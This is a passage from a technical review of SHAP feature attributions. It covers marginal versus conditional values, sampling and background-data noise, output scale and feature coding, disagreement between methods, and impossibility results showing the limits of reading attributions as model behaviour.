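Frye and colleagues' other main argument concerns discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted a copy to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. For the adjusted copy, marginal SHAP gave sex an average attribution of zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar results for both networks. An auditor with only the marginal values might clear a model that used other features to reach the same decisions. The conditional values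 are a useful warning here, but they cannot show that a model uses other features as a stand-in for sex, because any feature that matters to the prediction and differs between men and women will give sex some conditional credit.

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In their examples, a loan applicant wants to know about the lender's model, while a biologist cares about the disease and would happily swap one accurate model for another.

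For the applicant, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This follows partly from the definition of marginal SHAP, which for such a model measures exactly how much moving a feature to its average changes the log-odds of default. The example still shows that conditional attributions can lead an applicant to change a feature the model ignores.

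For the biologist, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because it gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But they got a similar benefit with marginal SHAP by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours on a laptop for the conditional calculation.

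Frye and colleagues proved that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional SHAP values approach a measure of how well each feature predicts the label, whatever the model does internally. To check this, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features in a survey of drug use, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with conditional SHAP on a single model. Conditional SHAP is therefore better for learning which features carry information about the label. To learn which inputs a particular model responds to, marginal SHAP is the better choice, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most uses of explainable AI.

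### What each choice costs

The drawback of marginal SHAP is that it relies on artificial inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. When marginal SHAP replaces only the third feature, the new value almost never equals that product.

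Conditional SHAP is hard to estimate because it needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, for every coalition. The obvious method is to average over training cases that share the known values, but with continuous features there may be none. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the case is unique, whichever feature joins first identifies the case completely and receives all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same attribution. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and seven of its ten features had coefficients of zero. With a tiny amount of noise added to the data, this method gave all ten features identical attributions.

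Smoothing avoids the collapse by averaging over similar cases, but the user must decide how similar. Frye and colleagues instead trained neural networks to estimate the conditional averages. Newer proposals use tabular foundation models (networks pretrained on many tables) or, in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), a statistical model of how the features depend on one another. *RelShap* (2026) notes that an estimated distribution can introduce dependencies that are not in the data. It also describes a compromise that keeps only the artificial inputs a second model classifies as realistic, which makes the explanation depend on that model. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, estimates neither the conditional values nor the marginal ones.

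Conditional attributions can be surprising even when they are estimated perfectly. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model 100x + y, with three equally common cases of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but when x is 1, it lowers y's conditional attribution from +16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y is a sign of a high output.

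Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of one feature. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the analyst explains its output when both are 1. A and B each get 0.375. If the analyst adds C, a copy of B, to the list, A rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, even though the model's outputs have not changed. If B were a protected characteristic and C a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different amounts of influence depending on whether they listed both features.

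### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, and they also object to both versions' use of additivity. Additivity has a clear meaning for people who play two games and collect two payoffs, but it is less clear why an explanation should have this property. Without it, other rules become possible, including one that splits the total equally among all features that aren't dummies. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it would ignore the coefficients.

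For some other models, the Shapley value makes the same equal split. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with a mean of 0, and the case is (10, 0.1). The output is 1. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets ½, although one is a hundred times the other and a small change in the second moves the output much more. This split depends on the means. If both are 1 instead of 0, the attributions become +4.95 and −4.95. Still, the example shows that axioms about fair payment don't guarantee an answer to the question a user has in mind. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves the stronger result that, in models with yes-or-no features, a feature irrelevant to a prediction can outrank a relevant one.

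The comparison built into SHAP may not suit the user either. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened and not another. SHAP instead explains why the output differs from the average output, which may not match the output for any actual case.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, also consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They proved that if a method satisfies three of them and responds smoothly to changes in the model, then for a nearly linear model it must give each feature approximately the model's slope for that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline. They keep only linearity, which covers additivity. They first choose attributions for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They then approximate any continuous model by a sum of many such models with small boxes,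 and add up the attributions.

For two features between 0 and 1, the approach's simplest rule gives x₁ the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies evenly over its range. For the model f = x₁, this rule gives x₁ an attribution equal to its value, but it always gives x₂ an attribution of ½, although the model ignores x₂. Other choices of attributions for the boxes reproduce several existing methods. The approach makes the assumptions easier to see, but the user still has to choose the attributions for a box, much as a SHAP user has to choose a value function.

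Other recent work looks for better replacement values in particular fields. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a language model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. SHAP measures a word's effect by replacing it with other words, which can themselves be positive or negative. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, and "practice is fun but brief" 51%. Comparing the two makes "plot" look like a positive word only because "practice" is more negative. Lu proposes giving more weight to replacements that give the model little information about the label.

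*OperatorSHAP* (2026) deals with networks that simulate physical systems. A baseline of zero means no heat in a model of heat, but in a model of fluid moving through rock, zero permeability means a solid barrier, so treating a patch of rock as "absent" changes the whole flow. The paper compared attributions from a zero baseline and an average one, measuring the faithfulness of each against its own reference, and found little difference. Users evidently can't choose a baseline from such scores. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution, in line with Sarpong and Commey, who argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that the value function is often the most consequential one.

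### Why neither version is a causal effect in the world

Janzing and colleagues state that the intervention in "interventional" SHAP is on the model's inputs and the effect is on its output. The name can be misread as referring to a person's actions in the world, which usually change several inputs at once. Suppose the applicant with 16 points closes two unused credit cards, which reduces her accounts from nine to seven and her credit limit by a quarter. Changing only the number of accounts in the model would lower her score to 15. But her debt is now 80% of her limit instead of 60%, which adds two points, so her score rises to 17.

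The model's output is also distinct from the real-world outcome it predicts. If a clerk deleted the record of a borrower's late payment, her risk score would fall by nine points, but she would be no more likely to repay.

Conditional SHAP accounts for correlations between features, but not for their causes. Borrowers with many accounts may use less of their credit because the accounts raise their limit, or because they have higher incomes. The conditional average is the same in both cases, but the effect of opening an account differs. Similarly, in the gene experiment, conditional SHAP found more of the causal genes by spreading credit over groups of correlated genes, but this does not identify which genes in a group are causal.

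For an attribution to reflect the real consequences of changing a feature, it would need a causal model of the features, as Lu notes, and one is seldom available. Sarpong and Commey add that researchers rarely state the assumptions that would justify a causal reading. Kumar and colleagues discuss asymmetric Shapley values, a method that incorporates causal knowledge by using only the joining orders in which causes come before their effects. In the duplicate example with conditional averages, this method gives (1, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0, 1) if x₂ causes x₁. In the second case, all the credit goes to the feature the model doesn't use.

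## How attributions vary when the model stays fixed

When two models receive different attributions for the same applicant, the difference may not come from the models. A second run of SHAP on the first model might have differed from the first run by just as much. A comparison of models therefore needs a control that measures how much attributions vary when the model and the applicant stay the same.

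A fixed model's attributions can vary for two reasons. First, the software may estimate them from a random sample, so the error differs between runs. More computation reduces this error. Second, someone may change a setting that defines the quantity being estimated, such as the cases that supply values for absent features. The old and new attributions can then both be exactly right, and more computation will not remove the difference between them.

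### What Kernel SHAP samples

Marginal SHAP runs the model once per background row for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction exactly takes about 100,000 runs for ten features and about 6.6 million for 16.

Kernel SHAP saves time by sampling coalitions of features. *RelShap* describes the code as first dividing the draws among coalition sizes, then drawing coalitions of each size. With n features, size s gets a share proportional to 1/[s(n − s)], as is the total of Lundberg and Lee's regression weights for that size. With 16 features, about a third of the draws go to the 32 coalitions, out of 65,536, that have just one feature present or just one absent. The 12,870 coalitions with eight features present get less than 4% of the draws. If the budget exceeds 2ⁿ − 2, the software lists every coalition instead.

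According to the SHAP package's documentation, the default budget is 2n + 2,048 coalitions for a model with n features. This covers every coalition for models with up to 11 features, but only about 3% of them for a model with 16. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for conditional Shapley values, reports that drawing each coalition together with its complement reduces the variance of the estimates significantly. In an example in *Shapley Values* (2025), 256 paired samples gave very accurate estimates on average.

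The background data are often a random sample too. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) warns that the SHAP library can silently draw 100 rows from a larger background dataset, with no fixed seed.

The lending scorecard has only five features, so SHAP can evaluate all 32 coalitions, and the attributions vary only with the random choice of background borrowers. The applicant's attribution for her late payment is nine times the share of background borrowers who have never paid late. With 100 random borrowers, that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the attribution of +7.2 has a standard error of about 0.4, and the late payment stays in first place. But her attributions for having no home loan (+0.6) and for her nine accounts (+0.5) are close. If those two features are unrelated in the data, about one background sample in fifteen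 will reverse their order.

### Five runs of the same explanation

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured this kind of variation on four datasets: German Credit (16 features), Diabetes (8), ACS Income (8), and Give Me Some Credit (10). The task in Give Me Some Credit is to predict serious delinquency within two years, as on Chi and Birbil's card. The researchers trained five kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost boosted trees, and two neural networks (a multilayer perceptron and an FT-Transformer). They explained every test case five times with Kernel SHAP, using a new random seed and 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

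The researchers used three measures of disagreement. The Euclidean distance compares two lists of attributions, the Jaccard distance compares the sets of three top-ranked features, and a measure based on rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings, with more weight on the top places. To judge whether a distance was large, they worked out what randomised explanations would produce. For the Euclidean distance, they twice divided a fixed total among the features at random, giving most of it to a third of them. For rankings, they made two noisy copies of a common order. They then counted how many pairs of runs had a distance above the lowest of these reference levels.

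By Euclidean distance, almost none did. By the top-three measure, the share for the FT-Transformer was 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

The contrast is partly due to the reference levels. Two different sets of three features are at least 0.5 apart, and the top-three level is below that, so the 49% is how often two runs named different sets. The Euclidean level is very high, at about 0.125 for ten features under the researchers' formula. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation based on all the training data. Differences this small can still change a ranking, because many of the attributions on this dataset are also small.

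The feature ranked first also varied between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons, compared with 4% on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. For 68% of the 9,000 test borrowers, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a German Credit applicant to whom the FT-Transformer gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is far from typical, since for the median applicant in the dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four runs.

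The example shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Predictions with a probability between 40% and 60% generally had less stable explanations than those above 90% or below 10%. But on Give Me Some Credit, several kinds of model showed more disagreement for the confident predictions.

The researchers also retrained each model with different seeds to see whether this caused more disagreement between explanations than rerunning the explainer. It usually did on German Credit and Diabetes, which have only 790 and 313 training cases. On the two large datasets, rerunning the explainer caused more disagreement. Someone who compared two models trained on one of the large datasets by explaining each model once could easily mistake the explainer's noise for a difference between the models.

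### What remains when every coalition is counted

The coalition budget in these experiments was 256 for the datasets with eight features and 1,024 for Give Me Some Credit, enough to cover every coalition in each case. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that sampling variance is then zero, provided the way of calculating each coalition's value stays fixed. The 49% on Give Me Some Credit therefore comes from the background rows alone. Each run returned the exact Shapley values for its own background sample of 100 borrowers. The documentation of the R package kernelshap likewise describes values for up to eight features as exact only "with respect to the selected background data".

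Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the user wanted to know. If the user wants to compare with all the training data, 100 rows give only an estimate, which improves with more rows. On Diabetes, disagreement fell to practically zero when the researchers used all 313 training cases. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks when the background was the whole training set. Every run then used the same rows, so the remaining differences came from the choice of coalitions, since each run covered only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible ones.

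For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests summarising the background with k-means, which replaces the data with a small number of cluster centres. This made repeated runs agree closely, but for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. The cluster centres need not be real borrowers, and they define a different average. A user who chose the background with the closest agreement between runs would have picked the one furthest from the training data.

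A lender may also change the comparison group on purpose. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a declined applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in her score. When she was compared with narrowly passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, her revolving credit use contributed most. Both explanations are correct, and a larger sample of either group would not make them agree.

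### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers produce log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds can change how SHAP ranks the features, even though the conversion never changes which of two applicants is riskier. This is because SHAP averages outputs, and the average of several log-odds does not convert to the average of the probabilities. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, half the cases have log-odds of 0 (50%) and half have log-odds of 4 (98%). The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

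Suppose a model has two features, late payment and credit use. When only the late payment is known, the model's outputs over the background average 2 in log-odds and 74% in probability. When only credit use is known, the output is always 1.5 in log-odds, or 82%. The feature with the higher average output when only that feature is known gets the larger attribution. That is the late payment on the log-odds scale (2 against 1.5) and credit use on the probability scale (82% against 74%).

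*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports a real model whose important features changed order between the two scales. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that the two scales agree when the overall variance is low, and recommends the probability scale for estimating a probability of default.

"SHAP values in log-odds" can mean two things. A user can explain the model's raw log-odds, in which case SHAP averages the log-odds directly, or give the SHAP package probabilities and select its "logit" option, in which case it averages the probabilities before converting to log-odds. In the example above, the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.05.

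The scale matters especially when comparing models, because software may automatically use different scales for different models. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), the explainers returned log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost, and probabilities for the other models. The researchers converted each model's attributions to shares of that model's total to plot them together. The shares are in common units, but some of the differences between models could still come from using log-odds for some and probabilities for others.

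### How a feature is coded

An explainer can receive ages in years or in bands. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained an income model's prediction for one person both ways. Age in years was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they divided the age range into 12 equal bands and replaced each age with the median age in its band, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model was the same.

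In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each coding. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. These figures combine the effects of coding and retraining, so they don't measure how much attributions vary when the model stays fixed.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows how rounding ages affects a Kernel SHAP explanation when the model is fixed. Kernel SHAP builds each artificial row from some of the case's values and some of a background row's values, and rounding the age before or after this step produces the same row. Explaining a model that first rounds ages is therefore identical to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against a background with rounded ages. Rounding changes both the case and the background, so it changes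 the target of the explanation.

On the scorecard, for example, the applicant is 45, and the card subtracts two points for anyone aged 52 or over. If the lender puts her in a band from 45 to 64 and uses the midpoint, 54.5, as her age, her score falls from 16 to 14 and the attribution for her age changes from positive to negative.

Patel also compared the effect with the explainer's noise on 120 test cases, using a random forest trained on census data. Rerunning Kernel SHAP with nothing changed moved the age attribution by a median of 0.00036. Dividing ages into three equal-width bands moved it by 0.0215, 59 times as much. Using ten bands with equal numbers of people moved it by 2.4 times the noise. The repeats apparently used the same 40 background rows, so this noise comes only from sampling coalitions, and fresh rows would have raised it.

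In Patel's results, putting one feature into bands hardly changed the typical ranking. The median overlap between the top three features before and after was 100%, and the predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases. Hwang and colleagues' example shows that a large drop in rank is possible, but Patel's results suggest it is not the usual effect.

With LIME's own binning turned off, rerunning LIME changed the age attribution about five times as much as rerunning SHAP did, relative to each method's total. Banding age changed LIME's attribution by more than this rerun noise in only two of six codings. A researcher who had not rerun LIME could have reported all six changes as effects of the coding. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* likewise found that SHAP separated features more reliably than the methods it was compared with.

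### When methods disagree about one model

Practitioners often run several explanation methods and find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often met such conflicts. Nearly all thought the sizes of LIME and SHAP values couldn't be compared, so by disagreement they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures, applied them to six methods on four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. In a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed that people settled conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

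*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, reports the same pattern. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but they agreed only weakly on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could be due to chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

*XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even on the direction of a feature's effect, and treats agreement among them as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests, because LIME on tabular data and marginal SHAP both run the model on artificial combinations of feature values. If the model behaves oddly on those combinations, both explanations can be misleading in the same way.

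LIME and SHAP can disagree without either method having failed. On the scorecard, LIME gives the applicant's credit use +6.4 and SHAP gives it +3.0, with no sampling error in either number. The numbers differ because LIME compares her band of credit use with the other bands, while SHAP compares her with the average borrower. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same features, value function and baseline, then measuring each method's error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

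The same precautions apply to a comparison of two models. The analyst can use the same output scale, feature coding, background rows and coalitions for both, so that random draws don't add to the difference between them. Repeating the comparison with new rows and coalitions shows whether that difference is larger than the noise.

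## What an attribution tells you about how the model will behave

Users often wrongly conclude that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the score, and that a feature with an attribution of zero doesn't matter. Neither conclusion follows, even for the lending scorecard, and even when the attribution is computed without sampling error and reported with all its settings.

In the scorecard example, the average borrower uses 30% of her credit limit, which adds 3 points to her score. A borrower who uses 20% gets 2 points, so SHAP gives her credit use an attribution of −1.0, even though using more credit would raise her score. A borrower who uses exactly 30% gets an attribution of zero, even though each additional tenth of her limit would add a point. Because points are proportional to credit use, someone who knows the average can divide the first borrower's attribution, −1.0,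 by her distance from the average, −0.1, to get the card's rate of 10. This doesn't work for the second borrower, because her attribution and her distance from the average are both zero.

This correction also fails for a curved model. For example, if f(x) = x² − x and the background data has an average x of 0 and an average x² of 0.6, the average output is 0.6. The output for a case at x = 1 is 0. Because x is the only feature, its SHAP value is the difference between the two outputs, −0.6. But the slope at that case, 2x − 1, is +1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. For the model 2.5x² − x, with the same case and background data, the case's output and the average output are both 1.5, so the SHAP value is zero, while the slope at the case is +4.

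SHAP compares the case with the background, which may lie on a distant part of the curve, whereas the slope describes how the model's output responds to small changes to the case.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such misreadings are possible for any case and any local behaviour, provided the model can be complex enough. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

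- Completeness is another name for efficiency, the axiom that the attributions add up to the case's output minus the average output.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity because it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but their proof doesn't cover it.

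They also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around the case, and that at least one training case in the background data lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Linear models don't meet this condition, but large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from straight-line pieces, do.

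The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution. It keeps the behaviour near the case fixed and tilts the model further away until the average output has the required value. Suppose the case is x = 1, the user asks about values between 0.5 and 1.5, and half the background data are at x = 0 and half at x = 2. These three models all receive the same attribution:

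| Output for x ≥ 0.5 | Output for x < 0.5 | Output at 0, 1 and 2 | Average over background | SHAP at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 13x − 6 | −6, 1, 2 | −2 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | 12x − 5 | −5, 1, 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 − x | 11x − 4 | −4, 1, 0 | −2 | 3 | −1 |

The three models also give the case the same score, but raising x slightly raises one model's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. Conversely, a model that outputs x everywhere matches the model in the top row at every value of x from 0.5 upwards, but its attribution is 0 instead of 3.

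### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know, for example, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near the case. She may use any rule that turns the attribution into an answer, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model that rises, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model that falls. The theorem is that

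specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gets 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gets 1 + 0. A rule that uses only the attribution can't improve on this total of 1. The rising and falling models in the table both have an attribution of 3, so any such rule gives the answer "falls" with the same probability p for both. It is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1.

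"No better than random guessing" therefore describes what a user can guarantee when she knows nothing more about the model. It doesn't mean that half of all readings will be wrong in practice.

For small enough changes, the gradient (the list of the model's slopes at the case) can always distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does. Methods covered by the theorem can't guarantee this however small the changes are, because their attributions still depend on distant background data. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

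### Experiments on trained networks

Training might make networks regular enough for the usual readings to work anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age. The other three were the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks to similar accuracy with different random seeds, then explained each network's predictions on 20 test cases.

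To find the true answers, they ran the networks on 20 copies of each case for each feature, changing only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For the task on recourse, meaning changes that would improve a person's result, they checked whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output. For the task on spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of a set of comparison cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using the signed value for recourse and the size for spurious features, with 40 different cut-offs.

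SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) did much better than guessing, though they often failed. On images, every method was close to guessing. LIME's better results may not apply to its default version for tabular data, because the researchers drew LIME's altered copies from a normal distribution centred on the case and used no bins.

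The recourse results are evidence against using the sign of a SHAP value to predict the effect of changing a feature, but not against every use of SHAP values. In the test, an attribution above the cut-off was taken to mean that raising the feature would help. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, the SHAP value is negative whenever the feature is below its average, even though raising the feature would help, so going by the sign would fail for about half the cases. But a user who knew the average could work out the coefficient from the SHAP value. The sign's dependence on the baseline may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No case lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution never has the opposite sign to the coefficient.

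### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of a given kind, and training may seldom produce models like those in the table, which change direction or steepness abruptly at 0.5. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if there is a limit on how steep the model can be. Even straight-line models can have the same attribution and opposite slopes. With the same background, the models x and 2 − x both have an attribution of zero at x = 1.

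They also calculated how often SHAP has the opposite sign from the slope in a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a background in which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, this happens for between a quarter and half of the models.

With n = 2 and the background from the first curved example, SHAP is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. Predicting the slope's sign from SHAP's is therefore hardly better than always answering "falls", which would be wrong 31% of the time. A user who knew that the model had this form could calculate the slope exactly as 5 × SHAP + 4, but users of an opaque model usually lack that knowledge.

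SHAP was designed to compare a case with a background, and it does this correctly. The theorem is consistent with that, but it applies to a further inference that people make. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

### Querying the model directly

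Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near a case, for example, a user can draw n random values for it within a distance δ, run the model on each, and report an effect if the output ever changes by more than a set amount. This test never reports an effect for a feature that has none. Suppose the feature can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. The test then detects the effect with a probability of at least

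1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs give a probability above 90%. That is about a fifth of the number of runs that exact marginal SHAP needs with 100 background rows.

The guarantee depends on L, which users seldom know for a neural network. If L is higher than the user assumes, the test may miss narrow spikes in the output. Many practical questions are much simpler, though. For example, users can answer each of the applicant's questions about a different age or a cleared debt with one run of the scorecard.

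### Features that cannot change the prediction

The theorem doesn't apply to features with only two values, such as whether a trial uses a particular eligibility criterion, because these features have no range of values around the case. Huang, Marques-Silva and their colleagues have used logic to find similar problems for such features.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out that an irrelevant feature is never necessary to keep the prediction or to change it. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) connects these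 ideas with adversarial examples that alter as few features as possible.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a small classifier whose Shapley values have this flaw. Its features x₁ and x₂ can be 0 or 1, x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2, and its classes are 0, 1, 4 and 7. If x₁ = 1, the class is always 1. If x₁ = 0, the class depends on the six combinations of x₂ and x₃. One with x₂ = 1 gives class 7, one with x₂ = 0 gives class 4, and the other four, including both with x₃ = 2, give class 0.

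The case is (1, 1, 2), which is in class 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees that class, so x₁ is relevant and the other two features are not. All 12 combinations are equally likely, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The average outputs are:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| x₂ only | 5/3 |
| x₃ only | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₁, with or without the others | 1 |

With three features, Shapley's formula gives a weight of ⅓ to what a feature adds when it joins first or last, and ⅙ to what it adds when it joins either one of the others. Leaving out the terms that are zero, the attributions are

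φ₁ = ⅓(1 − 17/12) + ⅙(1 − 5/3) + ⅙(1 − ½) + ⅓(1 − ½) = 0

φ₂ = ⅓(5/3 − 17/12) ≈ 0.08

φ₃ = ⅓(½ − 17/12) + ⅙(½ − 5/3) = −0.5

The only feature that matters to the prediction, x₁, gets an attribution of zero, and x₃ gets the largest. Learning that x₁ = 1 lowers the average output if x₃ is unknown and raises it if x₃ is known, and these effects cancel. Classes 4 and 7 occur only when x₁ = 0, but they affect the average for every coalition that leaves out x₁. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) explains that the outputs in such examples are chosen to produce this result.

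The problem also occurs in models that predict quantities, so it can't be dismissed as the result of averaging class numbers that are often just names. One of Marques-Silva and colleagues' models has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 for x₂ = 0 and 1.5 for x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. The problem occurs in classifiers that output only 0 or 1 as well. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes one, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which changing any one of three features reverses the prediction. The fourth feature is irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value.

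*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to continuous models with limited steepness. But in Létoffé and colleagues' continuous example, x₂ is irrelevant only because x₁ is exactly 1 in the case being explained. If x₁ were slightly different, x₂ would affect the output over half its range, so calling x₂ unimportant is less clearly right than in the small classifier.

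### Corrected scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that the fault lies in the value function, not in Shapley's formula. It replaces the average output with a test of sufficiency. Under this test, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 if they aren't. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always gets zero. In the small classifier, x₁ gets 1 and the other two features get 0, and renaming the classes doesn't change these scores.

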